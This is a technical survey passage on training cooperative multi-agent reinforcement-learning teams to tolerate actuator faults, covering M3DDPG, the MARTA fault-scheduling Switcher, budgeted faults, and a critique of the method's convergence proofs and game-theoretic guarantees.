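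For discrete actions, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes a search that needs no gradient with respect to the action. The search tries replacing each agent's action with each alternative and keeps the replacement that changes the critic's estimate most, repeating this up to $K$ times. With $K=1$, it changes one agent's action completely, which is much closer to an actuator fault. The search takes more computation, since eight agents with ten actions each require 80 critic evaluations per round.

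M3DDPG's original results are now mainly of historical interest. Li, Wu and colleagues tested it in four small games in which a cooperating side faces an opponent, such as three slow predators chasing faster prey. In all four, the cooperating side scored highest when it was trained with M3DDPG and the opponent with MADDPG, and lowest when the algorithms were swapped. They then froze each cooperating side and trained a new opponent solely to disrupt it. Against these opponents, the M3DDPG agents earned more reward than the MADDPG agents in every game.

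These tests show better robustness to a changed opponent. They provide little evidence about actuator faults, because no teammate failed in them and none of the games was fully cooperative. M3DDPG is still a common baseline, and *SAJA* (2025) includes it as a defence.

### Why constant attack makes a team too cautious

Two robots can lift a heavy load together or carry small loads separately. The joint lift earns 10 if both robots work and 0 if one fails. Working separately earns 6, and for simplicity a fault doesn't change that. If a fault occurs with probability $q$, the lift earns $10(1-q)$ on average, so it is the better choice whenever

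$$10(1-q)>6,\qquad\text{that is, } q<0.4.$$

If the team trains with a fault at every step, the lift always earns 0, so the robots learn to work separately. When faults actually occur 5% of the time, they earn 6, while lifting would earn 9.5 on average, so they lose more than a third of the available return. Random injection would have taught them to lift at any fault rate below 40%, so the designer's estimate of the rate could have been wrong by a factor of seven without changing what they learned.

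The loss is even larger if the robots can check each other before choosing. They could then lift when both work and separate when one has failed, earning $0.95\times10+0.05\times6=9.8$ on average. A team trained with a fault at every step never sees a healthy partner, so it can't learn to tell a healthy partner from a failed one.

Evidence of this caution appeared soon after M3DDPG. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found M3DDPG's worst-case assumption useful in very competitive games but too pessimistic in mixed and fully cooperative ones. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2024), Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the caution to the assumption that all the other agents are hostile, since an attacker is unlikely to control them all. In their 2026 conference slides, Mguni and colleagues call always-on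 adversaries "often the wrong fault model" because real failures tend to be sparse. They are promoting a competing method, which they report beat M3DDPG in a direct comparison, but the lift example shows that their argument is sound.

Constant attack can also leave a team with nothing to learn. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, give the example of a small cooperative game where one of the partner's actions gives both players −1, whatever the learner does. An adversarial partner always picks that action, so the learner cannot improve the result by changing its behaviour. They therefore allow only partners whose play would be optimal with some teammate. In the same game, such a partner exposes the weakness of a learner that always plays one move, and the learner becomes robust by mixing two moves equally.

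A similar restriction worked in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), where an adversary searched for difficult partners but could choose only valid cooperative ones. The resulting agent learned faster and scored higher with a simulated human than four baselines did, so adversarial choice can beat random sampling in cooperative tasks. But both restrictions are designed for unfamiliar partners who are still trying to succeed. A jammed actuator doesn't behave like such a partner, and a rule that excludes senseless behaviour would exclude many of the faults the team needs to practise handling.

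### The case for an adversary at every step

Always-on training does not require an estimate of when faults happen. If the opponent may also leave actions unchanged, the maximin value is a lower bound on the team's expected return under every schedule of the same faults. Random injection gives no such bound. The team that lifts because faults are rare earns 9.5 on average, but it earns nothing once an attacker takes permanent control of one robot, and working separately is the correct policy against such an attacker.

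Training against an opponent that keeps learning also seems to prepare a team better for such attackers than training against a fixed one. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperating agents to resist teammates that take more than their share. It then trained a new free-rider to exploit each finished team and measured the free-rider's advantage as a ratio that approaches 1 as the benefit of free-riding disappears. The ratio was 1.8 to 2.2 for teams trained against a fixed exploiter and about 1.2 to 1.5 for teams trained against a learning one. A free-rider is trained to benefit itself rather than to make the task fail, so this is indirect evidence about hostile agents and weaker evidence about breakdowns.

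A small perturbation limit addresses the criticism that the team becomes too cautious. If the opponent can weaken a robot's grip by at most 10%, and the robots can still lift the object with that grip, the team learns to lift. Published limits are often far smaller. Li, Wu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* tuned M3DDPG with values between 0.00001 and 0.01, and *SAJA* used 0.001.

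Recent work on distributionally robust training, a related approach, supports moderate limits. These methods prepare a team for the worst environment within a fixed radius of the training environment. An action fault changes the environment by altering how likely each next state is, though these methods usually cover other changes too.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports that such training need not reduce performance in the original environment and sometimes improves it. On one hard StarCraft map, small radii improved performance under changed conditions, while large ones made the team overly conservative. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) found that average return in the original environment of a risky coordination game fell from 0.366 to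 between 0.33 and 0.35, or roughly 4% to 10%. Robust training helped when conditions changed substantially, but radii above 0.2 brought little further gain. That experiment used only three random seeds.

So worst-case training doesn't have to make a team overly cautious, but with actuator faults, a limit small enough to prevent caution can also rule out the failures that matter. Training with a partner whose push is off by 0.001 doesn't prepare an agent for one whose motor has died. Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic version keeps the complete override but makes it rare, which would let the two robots keep lifting. However, the timing is random, so at a 10% fault rate shared among four agents, the agent making the two-step crossing would again fail during the crossing in only 4.9% of episodes.

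## Learning when and whom to fail

A schedule that responds to the state could inject a fault during that two-step crossing in every episode and at no other time. This is selective injection, which places faults in chosen states because they do more damage there. A designer could mark the dangerous cells in Traffic Junction by hand, but in most tasks nobody knows beforehand which states those are, and they change as the team learns to cope with failures.

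MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm) trains a separate learner to find these states. Mguni, Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025). An expanded version appeared at ICML 2026 under a different title.

### From timed attacks to timed faults

The idea of choosing when to cause a failure comes from attacks on single agents. In the video game Pong, a wrong move loses the point if the ball is about to reach the paddle, but hardly matters if the ball is on the far side. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference to attack trained game-playing agents as rarely as possible, since attacks at every step are easier to detect. Each attack slightly alters the screen image so that the agent picks the action it would normally be least likely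 to take.

They wrote the timing problem as an optimisation. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the attacker strikes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker minimises the agent's expected return subject to

$$\sum_t b_t\le\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the number of attacks allowed. Trying every schedule is hopeless, because even a 40-step episode has $2^{40}$ of them, or about a trillion. The attacker therefore uses a shortcut and strikes whenever the gap between the agent's most and least likely actions,

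$$G(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s),$$

reaches a threshold $\beta$. If the agent moves up with probability 95% and down with probability 2%, the gap is 0.93, and a threshold of 0.8 triggers an attack. If the probabilities are 35% and 32%, the gap is 0.03 and the attacker waits. For agents that learn values instead of probabilities, a softmax converts one into the other. In five Atari games, this attack reduced the reward as much as an attack at every step did, with about a quarter as many strikes.

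The gap measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, not how much return a wrong action loses. A nearly deterministic policy has a gap close to 1 everywhere, even on an empty road. The method also attacks a single agent that has finished learning. It has no rule for choosing among teammates, and its threshold doesn't change if the agent gets better at recovering.

*Timing is Everything* (2022), whose first author is also Mguni, replaces the fixed threshold with a learned decision about whether to act in each state. Its learner is penalized for acting, so it compares the value of acting now, minus the penalty, with the value of not acting. MARTA makes the same comparison, except that the penalized action is a fault and the learner gains when the team loses.

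### The Switcher, the Adversary and the team

MARTA adds two learners to the $N$ cooperating agents. The Adversary supplies a fault policy $\sigma_i$ for each agent $i$, which can be uniformly random or trained to lower the team's return. The Switcher decides at each step whether a fault occurs and which agent it hits. It picks a number $g_t$ from

$$\{0,1,\dots,N\},$$

where 0 means no fault and $i$ means that agent $i$ fails. Without the 0, some agent would have to fail at every step, and the method would be another form of always-on training.

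The Switcher maximises

$$v_S=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)+c\,\mathbf{1}[g_t\ne 0]\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action that the environment receives, $c$ is the switching cost, and the indicator is 1 on faulty steps and 0 on the rest. The minus sign turns the team's losses into the Switcher's gains. A one-step fault that lowers the team's return by 3 earns the Switcher $3-c$, so it has no reason to cause faults that do less harm than they cost. The team and the Adversary never pay $c$. The team maximises its ordinary return with the faults included, and a trained Adversary minimises the same return.

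A single opponent could choose both which agent fails and what that agent does, but with eight agents and ten actions each, it would have 81 options at every step, one for each action of each agent and one for doing nothing. Splitting the two jobs leaves the Switcher with nine options and each fault policy with ten. It also lets a designer change what a faulty agent does, for example from taking random actions to having a stuck control, without changing how the Switcher works. However, the Switcher can fail only one agent at a time. Allowing every combination of the eight agents would require 256 options.

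In the 2025 implementation, Mguni and colleagues train the team's policies and the worst-case fault policies with QMIX. They train the Switcher with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy that earns a high return while keeping its choices partly random so that it continues to explore. The published settings for the Switcher include a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.99. The team's algorithm can be replaced, and other experiments use VDN or MADDPG.

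### The training loop

Each step of an episode runs as follows.

1. The team's policies propose an intended action for every agent, and the fault policies propose a fault action for every agent.
2. If a fault is already under way, it ends with the termination probability $q$. If it continues, the same agent stays faulty. Otherwise the Switcher picks $g_t$.
3. If $g_t=i$, the simulator replaces agent $i$'s intended action with its fault action. If $g_t=0$, it leaves all actions alone.
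4. The environment carries out the joint action and returns the next state $s'$ and the team's reward $r$.
5. The program stores a record of the step for each learner.

After each episode, the program updates the team, the Switcher and the Adversary, each from its own buffer of records. The buffers hold the following:

| Buffer | After a faulty step | After a healthy step |
|---|---|---|
| Team | State, executed joint action, next state, $r$ | State, intended joint action, next state, $r$ |
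| Adversary | State, executed joint action, next state, $-r$ | Nothing |
| Switcher | State, number of the faulty agent, next state, $-r-c$ | State, 0, next state, $-r$ |

Suppose the left car intends to brake at the junction, its fault action is gas, and the Switcher makes it fail. The car causes a collision, and the team loses 10 points. With $c=1$, the team's record contains the action "gas" and a reward of $-10$, the Adversary's contains $+10$, and the Switcher's contains $+9$.

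The pseudocode needs a few repairs to run as intended. As written, its last storage line comes after the branches for faulty and healthy steps, so it runs in both cases and adds a false record after every fault. In the junction example, the team's buffer would also contain the left car's intended action, "brake", followed by a collision, and the cars would learn that braking causes crashes. The line belongs only in the branch for healthy steps.

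The pseudocode also empties all the buffers at the start of each episode. This suits algorithms that learn only from fresh data, but QMIX and SAC rely on records from many past episodes. The 2026 paper describes a single shared replay buffer instead of three. A shared buffer works equally well if each record holds the intended actions, the executed actions, $g_t$ and $r$, since the program can compute all three rewards from these. Old records show how much a fault hurt an earlier, weaker team, so a Switcher that learns from them may keep targeting a weakness that the team has already fixed. Its buffer should therefore be fairly short.

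With MAPPO, the faulty agent's policy didn't select the fault actions, so those steps should be used to train the critic but not to update that policy.

Lasting faults create a further problem because the Switcher cannot choose freely while one is under way. If its input doesn't show whether a fault is still active, it can't tell when it is free to choose in a given traffic situation and when it isn't, so its value estimates average over the two cases. Adding the index of the currently faulty agent to the Switcher's input solves this.

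A designer must also decide whether the Switcher sees the proposed actions. Mguni and colleagues describe a Switcher that sees both the intended and the fault actions before it decides, but in the pseudocode for the main version it sees only the state. The difference matters most for random faults. A Switcher that sees both actions can avoid the penalty for a fault action that matches the intended one, but it can also wait until the randomly drawn action is harmful. The healthy agents then train against a harsher mix of faults than the random policy would produce, which creates a train-test shift if the test uses plain random faults.

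After training, the designer discards the Switcher and the Adversary and deploys the team's policies. These still act on local observations, and Mguni and colleagues report no increase in running time.

### When a fault is worth its cost

The Switcher's choice is easiest to understand when there is no discounting and each fault lasts one step and doesn't affect the harm done by later faults. Let $\ell_i(s)$ be the drop in the team's expected return if agent $i$ fails in state $s$ instead of acting as intended. The Switcher gains $\ell_i(s)-c$ if it makes agent $i$ fail and zero if it causes no fault. Its best choice is therefore the agent with the largest $\ell_i(s)$, if this loss exceeds $c$.

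Suppose a car drives along a corridor, crosses a junction and leaves through an exit. The team loses 0.5 from a fault in the corridor, 6 from one at the junction and 3 from one at the exit. The table shows where the Switcher causes faults. In the two rows with a budget, it may cause one fault per trip without penalty.

| Setting | Corridor | Junction | Exit | Switcher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
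| $c=0$ | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes | 9.5 |
| $c=1$ | Waits | Strikes | Strikes | 7 |
| $c=4$ | Waits | Strikes | Waits | 2 |
| Budget of one | Waits | Strikes | Has none left | 6 |
| Budget of one, after training cuts the junction loss to 2 | Waits | Waits | Strikes | 3 |

Training changes these decisions because the team gets better at handling the faults it meets. Once the junction loss has fallen from 6 to 2, a Switcher with $c=1$ still strikes at the junction and the exit, but one with $c=4$ stops. The team therefore gets no practice with faults that lose it less than the cost $c$. With $c=4$, these include exit faults, which lose it 3 points each. If the team forgets how to handle the junction after the faults stop, the loss there rises above 4 and the Switcher starts again.

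The same rule delays faults early in training. An untrained foraging team collects almost nothing, so a member's failure barely reduces the total, and with a positive cost the Switcher has little incentive to inject a fault. Faults become worthwhile as the team learns to cooperate.

The Switcher incurs a penalty of $c$ for every faulty step, so longer faults carry a larger total penalty. A fault with termination probability $q$ has an expected penalty of $c/q$. With $q=0.5$ and $c=4$, this is 8, so even a fault that loses the team 6 points in total is not worth triggering. A designer who makes faults longer may therefore need to lower $c$.

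The paper's own condition for a strike is less direct. In terms of the team's value function $Q$, the Switcher should act when

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}}Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\min_{i,\,a_i}\,\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}Q(s,\mathbf{a})>c.$$

The left side is the value of the best joint action minus the value that remains after the worst action by the worst-placed agent. The inner maximum lets the healthy agents choose their best reply to the fault within the same step, which real teammates can't do. If the left car runs through the junction, then under the formula the car from above can brake at once and lose only about 0.1 points. In the simulator, that car has already chosen to drive on and loses 10. A Switcher that learns from executed actions takes the full loss into account, which is a good reason to build that version.

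The pseudocode for the Q-learning version also has the inequality reversed. It triggers a fault when the value after the fault, plus $c$, is at least as high as the value without one, so a program that followed it would inject faults where they lower the value by no more than $c$.

SAC softens the rule because it keeps the Switcher's choices partly random. If only one agent can fail, a strike that earns $\ell-c$ competes with a wait that earns nothing, and SAC's ideal policy strikes with probability

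$$P(\text{strike})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell-c)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. With $\tau=1$ and $c=1$, the Switcher strikes 99% of the time at the junction and 88% at the exit, but also 38% of the time in the corridor, where it loses by doing so. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 cuts the corridor figure to 0.7%. At $c=0$ and $\tau=1$, the probabilities are 62% in the corridor, over 99% at the junction and 95% at the exit, so even free faults fall more often where they hurt more. The temperature therefore affects selectivity as well as the cost does, and a designer who changes the scale of the rewards has to rescale both.

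### A limit instead of a price

A suitable cost is often hard to guess, so Mguni and colleagues offer MARTA-B, which gives the Switcher a budget of $n$ faults. MARTA-B adds the number left, $y$, to the state because the right decision depends on it. With one fault left, the Switcher should save it for the junction rather than use it in the corridor, but at the exit it should use any faults it has left.

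To see how it decides, let $D(s,y)$ be the most damage the Switcher can still do from state $s$ with $y$ faults left. If the next state is $s'$ whether or not a fault occurs, then

$$D(s,y)=\max\big\{D(s',y),\;\ell(s)+D(s',y-1)\big\}.$$

The options are to save the fault or to use it now and continue with one fewer. Using it is better when

$$\ell(s)>D(s',y)-D(s',y-1).$$

The right-hand side is how much the Switcher loses later by using a fault now. It has the same role as $c$, but it changes with the state and the number of faults left.

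With one fault left, the Switcher does not use it in the corridor, where it would do 0.5 points of damage, because the same fault could do 6 at the junction. At the junction it uses the fault, since waiting for the exit would do only 3 points of damage. After training has cut the junction loss to 2, the Switcher waits for the exit instead. With a budget of two faults, it uses one at the junction and the other at the exit.

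Discounting makes waiting less attractive. With $\gamma=0.99$, a loss of 3 at the exit is worth more than a loss of 2 at the junction only if the car reaches the exit within 40 steps.

A Switcher with a budget keeps causing faults as the team improves. The Switcher with $c=4$ stopped when no fault reduced the team's score by more than 4 points, but one with a budget of one moves on to the next most damaging place. This is useful when the designer wants to reduce every weakness as far as possible, but the faults continue even after the remaining losses have become trivial.

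The budgeted pseudocode doesn't specify what happens when the budget reaches zero. The simplest solution is to block every choice except 0. The pseudocode still applies the penalty $c$ to each fault, so a designer who wants only the limit should set $c$ to zero. It also has no rule for lasting faults. Each faulty step uses one unit of the budget, so a ten-step outage uses ten units.

Read literally, the constraint's formula allows $n$ faults over the whole training run, so a Switcher could use them all early on, while the team still plays poorly. Resetting this budget at the start of each episode prevents that and keeps the team exposed to faults throughout training.

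The pseudocode includes $y$ in the state from which the agents choose their actions, and it stores $g_t$ in their buffer. An agent that receives $y$ can drop all caution when $y=0$, because no more faults can come in that episode, but a deployed agent never has this information. The policies should therefore receive neither $y$ nor $g_t$. The central critic may use both during training, since the designer discards it afterwards.

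### What the Switcher did in Traffic Junction

Mguni and colleagues tested the effect of $c$ by training MARTA in Traffic Junction with different costs. Higher costs led to fewer faults, as the theory predicts. The range in the 2025 paper was narrow, from $-0.5$ to 0.5. Nearly half of these values are negative, and with those the Switcher earned a bonus for each fault, even a harmless one.

The positive values of $c$ were also small. If the experiments used the original 10-point collision penalty, then even at $c=0.5$, the highest cost tested, a fault only had to raise the chance of a collision by 5 percentage points to offset its cost. The experiment confirms that the cost works as a control, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the cost is high. Mguni and colleagues also ran it in only one environment.

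The 2025 paper also sets $c$ to zero unless it states otherwise. Mguni and colleagues note that as $c$ approaches zero, MARTA returns to classic robust training, in which the Switcher can gain from a fault in every state. So at $c=0$, any preference for particular states has to come from how the Switcher learns, for instance the randomness in SAC, or from its choice of agent.

A heatmap of the Traffic Junction grid shows where the trained Switcher caused faults during evaluation. Most were at the junctions and at the points where cars enter or leave the grid, with further concentrations at corners and side entries where cars merge into heavy traffic. Mguni and colleagues conclude that the Switcher learned to target places where one failure can cause collisions or hold up other cars.

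The pattern fits that explanation, but the map counts faults without dividing them by traffic. Where four roads meet in one central cell, four times as many cars pass through it as through a cell on any one incoming road, so a Switcher that picked cars at random would also produce a bright spot in the middle. Traffic explains the entry and exit points less easily, because every car on a road passes through all its cells, although cars that queue at an entry spend longer there. Counting faults per car per step in each cell would show how much of the pattern comes from targeting rather than traffic.

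### Choosing the cost or the budget

The most direct way to choose $c$ is to measure how much each fault lowers the return. This involves saving a sample of states from the episodes of a team that can already do the task, then running the simulator several times from each state. In one set of runs no agent fails, and in each of the other sets a different agent fails. The difference in average return between the runs without a fault and those where agent $i$ fails estimates $\ell_i(s)$. With 100 saved states, four agents and 20 repetitions per set, this takes 10,000 runs, which can be short if the effects of a fault appear quickly.

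The designer can then rank the losses and set $c$ in a gap between those worth training on and those worth ignoring. In the example above, any value of $c$ between 0.5 and 3 gives the same result, so the choice doesn't need to be precise. If there is no clear gap, the designer has to decide how large a loss from a single fault is acceptable and set $c$ to that value. The measurement has to be repeated during training because the losses and the worst places for a fault both change.

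Another method, which needs no estimate of the losses, is to choose a target for the share of faulty steps and adjust $c$ automatically, raising it when the Switcher exceeds the target and lowering it when the Switcher falls short. The target then acts as a soft constraint, but $c$ can no longer be interpreted as a tolerable loss.

A budget is the better choice when the designer knows roughly how many faults to expect but can't say how much harm they do. Maintenance records might show that a fleet rarely has more than one failure per trip and that a typical failure lasts five steps. A budget of five faulty steps per episode covers such a failure, though it also lets the Switcher spread those steps across the episode. The budget doesn't need to change if the designer rescales the rewards.

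Either method should be used with restraint on small teams. In a foraging test with only two agents, where one fault removes half the team, MARTA did worse than ordinary QMIX.

### Signs of a badly set Switcher

The average return during training is a poor measure of whether the Switcher is working, because it falls when faults become more harmful and rises when the team improves. Better measures are the share of faulty steps, each agent's share of the faults, and the team's return in separate test episodes without faults.

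If the share of faulty steps stays near zero, either the team has become robust or the Switcher has failed to learn. Forcing faults in the states with the largest measured losses shows which is true. If the team now loses less than $c$ from these faults, the Switcher gains nothing by injecting them, but a much larger loss means it has failed to find them.

A likely cause is that the Switcher stops triggering faults before the Adversary has learned to make them harmful. An untrained Adversary picks mostly arbitrary actions, so its faults may do less harm than the penalty $c$ for triggering them. The Switcher then learns to choose 0, and because the Adversary's buffer fills only on faulty steps, the Adversary gets no new data to learn from. Training with $c=0$ at first and raising it gradually gives the Adversary time to learn. Adding a few randomly timed faults to each episode would also let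 it keep learning.

A Switcher that attacks on nearly every step can be recognized by an attack rate that barely varies between states and is about as high on an empty road as at the junction. Nominal performance, the team's return when no fault occurs, also tends to fall, because the agents learn to be cautious under constant attack. The remedy is a higher $c$, or a budget, which makes constant attacks impossible. If the attack rate is still even across states after $c$ has been raised, the SAC temperature is probably too high.

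Fixation shows up in how the faults are divided among the agents. With four interchangeable agents, each should receive roughly a quarter of the faults over a long period. A 90% share for one agent suggests that the Switcher settled on a weakness early and stopped exploring others. In a mixed team, an uneven split may be correct, since a StarCraft team with a single healing unit, for example, is probably hurt most when that unit fails.

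Forcing each agent to fail in turn shows which explanation applies. If failures of the agents the Switcher rarely picks hurt the team as much as failures of the one it picks most, the Switcher is targeting those agents too rarely, and the healthy agents may be learning only to do without one particular teammate. Giving each agent a separate fault budget spreads the faults out, as does choosing the faulty agent at random in a fixed share of episodes while the Switcher still decides when the fault occurs.

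## What the game theory guarantees

MARTA's team, Switcher and Adversary all learn at once, so training can cycle, for example if the team fixes one weakness and an earlier one returns. Mguni and colleagues present theorems meant to show that an idealised version of MARTA converges instead. The core of their argument is sound, but it applies to an easier game than the one real teammates play, and several of the stronger claims don't follow from it.

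### The claims

The main theorem concerns the team's expected return $v(s\mid\pi,g)$ from state $s$ when the team follows the joint policy $\pi$ and the Switcher follows the policy $g$. Mguni and colleagues assume that the Adversary always makes its best reply to both, which leaves a contest between two sides. They claim that every state has a unique minimax value,

$$v^*(s)=\min_{g}\max_{\pi}v(s\mid\pi,g)=\max_{\pi}\min_{g}v(s\mid\pi,g).$$

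In the first expression, the Switcher commits to a policy and the team responds, while in the second the team commits first. If the two are equal, neither side loses by revealing its policy.

They add four further results:

- The solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Policies depend only on the current state, and no agent can raise the team's return by changing its own policy alone.
- A variant of Q-learning converges to the solution with probability 1 if it stores a separate value for every combination of state and actions (the tabular case).
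- Learning also converges when values are weighted sums of fixed features, such as a car's distance from the junction. The error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error those features allow, a factor of about 7 at $\gamma=0.99$.
- The same holds for the budgeted version, MARTA-B.

### Why there is a single fixed point

The proofs use a Bellman operator, a rule that takes a guess at the value of every state and returns a new guess. With $Q(s,\mathbf{a})=R(s,\mathbf{a})+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\mathbf{a},s')\,v(s')$, the operator is

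$$\mathcal{B}v(s)=\min\Big\{c+\min_{i,\,a_i}\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}Q(s,\mathbf{a}),\;\;\max_{\mathbf{a}}Q(s,\mathbf{a})\Big\}.$$

The first entry is the value of causing a fault now, including the penalty $c$, and the second is the value of continuing without one. The operator takes the smaller because the Switcher's objective is to make the team perform badly.

Suppose a team always stays in the same state and earns 1 point on a healthy step and nothing on a faulty one, with $c=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If $v$ is the current guess of the state's value, a fault gives $0.4+0.9v$ and continuing gives $1+0.9v$, so the operator returns the fault value, which is smaller. Starting from 0, the guess becomes 0.4 and then 0.76. Starting from 10, it becomes 9.4 and then 8.86. The gap between the two guesses shrinks from 10 to 9 to 8.1, and both approach 4, the only value the operator leaves unchanged.

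The same happens with any number of states. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ everywhere, the resulting $Q$ values differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the operator discounts the next state. Taking a maximum or a minimum can't widen the largest gap, and $c$ cancels out. So

$$\lVert\mathcal{B}v-\mathcal{B}v'\rVert\le\gamma\,\lVert v-v'\rVert,$$

where the bars denote the largest difference in any state. An operator with this property is called a contraction. Two fixed points at distance $d$ would have to satisfy $d\le\gamma d$, which is only possible if $d=0$. A fixed point also exists, because successive guesses move less and less and therefore converge. At $\gamma=0.99$, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 460 rounds.

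The published proof contains an easily repaired error here. It bounds the difference between the fault entry under one guess and the continue entry under another by $\gamma\lVert v-v'\rVert$. This bound is zero when the two guesses are identical, yet in the example above the entries differ by 0.6. The proof only needs to compare fault entries with fault entries and continue entries with continue entries.

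### From the operator to a learning rule

The learning theorems are less well supported. In the published Q-learning rule, the fault entry is $c$ plus an undiscounted value from the table for the current state, so an error in the table can carry over in full instead of shrinking. The rule still has only one fixed point when $c>0$, but it has infinitely many when $c=0$.

In a one-agent version of the example, working earns 1, idling earns 0, and $c=0$. If both table entries start at $-5$, the fault entry is $-5$, while continuing is worth $-3.5$ for working and $-4.5$ for idling. The rule takes the lower number each time, so both entries stay at $-5$, even though no policy can earn less than 0. With a negative $c$, the entries fall without limit.

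The 2025 experiments set $c$ to zero by default and also tried negative values, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover those settings. Their results stand because they used neural networks instead of this rule. The fix is to apply the choice between fault and no fault to the next state's values, inside the discounted term, which makes the rule a contraction for every $c$. The rule also differs between the theorem and its proof, since one takes the minimum of the two entries and the other the maximum.

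The proof for weighted features has a different gap. It measures distance by root-mean-square difference, and taking a maximum can increase that distance. If two equally weighted actions have value 0 and one rises to 1, the root-mean-square change is 0.71, but the maximum rises by 1. Multiplying by 0.99 reduces that rise only to 0.99, which is still larger than 0.71. Learning might still converge in a particular task, but the proof doesn't establish it. This objection and the one about $c=0$ come from checking the formulas, not from a published critique.

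The proof for MARTA-B is two sentences long and relies on the result for weighted features. When the fault budget is finite, a simpler proof uses induction on the number of faults left. With none left, the task is an ordinary one. Its values determine the values with one fault left, which determine those with two left, and so on.

### The assumptions

Mguni and colleagues assume that the rewards have finite variance, that the dynamics are ergodic (long-run averages don't depend on how a run begins) and that every Switcher policy causes only finitely many faults. For weighted features, they also assume limits on how fast states and rewards can grow and on how long the starting state can have an influence.

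The assumptions of ergodicity and finitely many faults conflict. An ergodic system keeps returning to its typical states, so if the Switcher follows a fixed rule that causes a fault in one of those states, it will cause infinitely many faults. A budget keeps the number of faults finite, but the remaining budget can only fall, so a system that includes it isn't ergodic. The contraction requires neither assumption, only bounded rewards and $\gamma<1$.

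A more serious restriction is that the operator chooses all healthy agents' actions together from the full state, like a central controller, which deployed agents can't do. Mguni and colleagues also state that their guarantees don't extend directly to deep neural networks, which QMIX, VDN and MADDPG all use. In their conference slides, they still present the theory as evidence that the Switcher is more than a heuristic. That is fair for the idealised problem, but the theory doesn't show that the trained networks solve it.

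### Where the switching cost enters

The main theorem defines $v^*$ by the team's return alone, while the operator adds $c$ on every faulty step, so its fixed point is a different quantity. In the single-state example, the Switcher causes a fault at every step and the team's return is 0. The operator's fixed point is $0.4/(1-0.9)=4$, which consists entirely of discounted switching costs.

If $c$ rises to 1.5, the Switcher no longer gains by causing faults, and the fixed point becomes 10. The theorem's $v^*$ is still 0, because its formula lets the Switcher cause faults without penalty, whatever the value of $c$. Read literally, the main theorem describes the worst case under unlimited faults without penalty, which is the classic always-on problem, and the selective behaviour appears only in the operator.

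Adding $c$ to the team's reward on faulty steps would make the two agree, since the team would then gain exactly what the Switcher loses. But it would also reward the team for visiting places where faults happen, which a designer would not want.

### Two agents without a shared coin

The operator lets the healthy agents reply to a fault within the same step, and a small game shows how much this can matter. Three agents simultaneously choose 0 or 1. The third is faulty, and the team scores 1 if both healthy agents match its choice and 0 otherwise. The opponent controlling the faulty agent knows the healthy agents' policies but not the outcome of any random draw.

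| What the healthy agents can do | Score they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| See the faulty action before choosing | 1 |
| Share a coin that the opponent can't see | 1/2 |
| Randomise independently | 1/4 |
| Play fixed actions | 0 |

For the third row, suppose the healthy agents choose 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The opponent can limit the score to the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. Their product is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most $1/16$, so the smaller one is at most $1/4$. The agents can reach $1/4$ by each flipping a separate fair coin. If they share one fair coin, they always choose the same number and match the faulty agent half the time.

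If the opponent commits first, its best policy is to flip a fair coin. The healthy agents can then both choose 0, which scores 1/2 on average, and they don't need to randomise. So when the healthy agents can only randomise independently, maximin is 1/4 and minimax is 1/2, and the difference is called a duality gap.

The shared coin closes the gap because it turns the healthy agents into a single player who chooses pairs of actions. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) sets out the classic minimax theorem, which shows that the two values are equal for two players who may randomise. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) points out that this theorem doesn't apply to teams whose members randomise separately. For such teams, *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the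 team-maxmin equilibrium, in which independent teammates secure the highest possible guarantee. That guarantee is 1/4 in the matching game.

MARTA's main theorem has the same problem, though this is an inference from Mguni and colleagues' definitions, and they don't discuss it. They give each agent its own random policy, with no shared coin. Because they build the Adversary's best reply into $v$, a counterexample has to use the Switcher's choice of agent. Suppose there are four robots. If robot 3 or 4 fails, the team scores 1 only if robots 1 and 2 both go to help it. If neither fails, the team scores 1. The choice of which robot fails corresponds to the choice between 0 and 1. Because the Switcher can randomise, the two sides of the theorem's equation are 1/2 and 1/4.

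Proving that the operator is a contraction doesn't rule out the gap, because swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum gives another contraction, and the two unique fixed points need not be equal. Another reason for doubt is how little computation the operator needs. Kalogiannis and colleagues note that finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is intractable even in games with three players. In a three-player game with a single round, the operator needs just one pass through the table of scores, so it can't solve that problem in general.

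### What can be computed instead

Kalogiannis and colleagues study adversarial team Markov games, in which a team with a common reward faces one opponent over many steps and everyone sees the state. In their algorithm, each team member repeatedly takes a small gradient step on its own policy while the opponent plays its best response, and at the end the algorithm computes a matching policy for the opponent. MARTA's setting can take this form if the Switcher and the Adversary merge into one opponent, the team receives $c$ for each fault, and all agents observe the full state.

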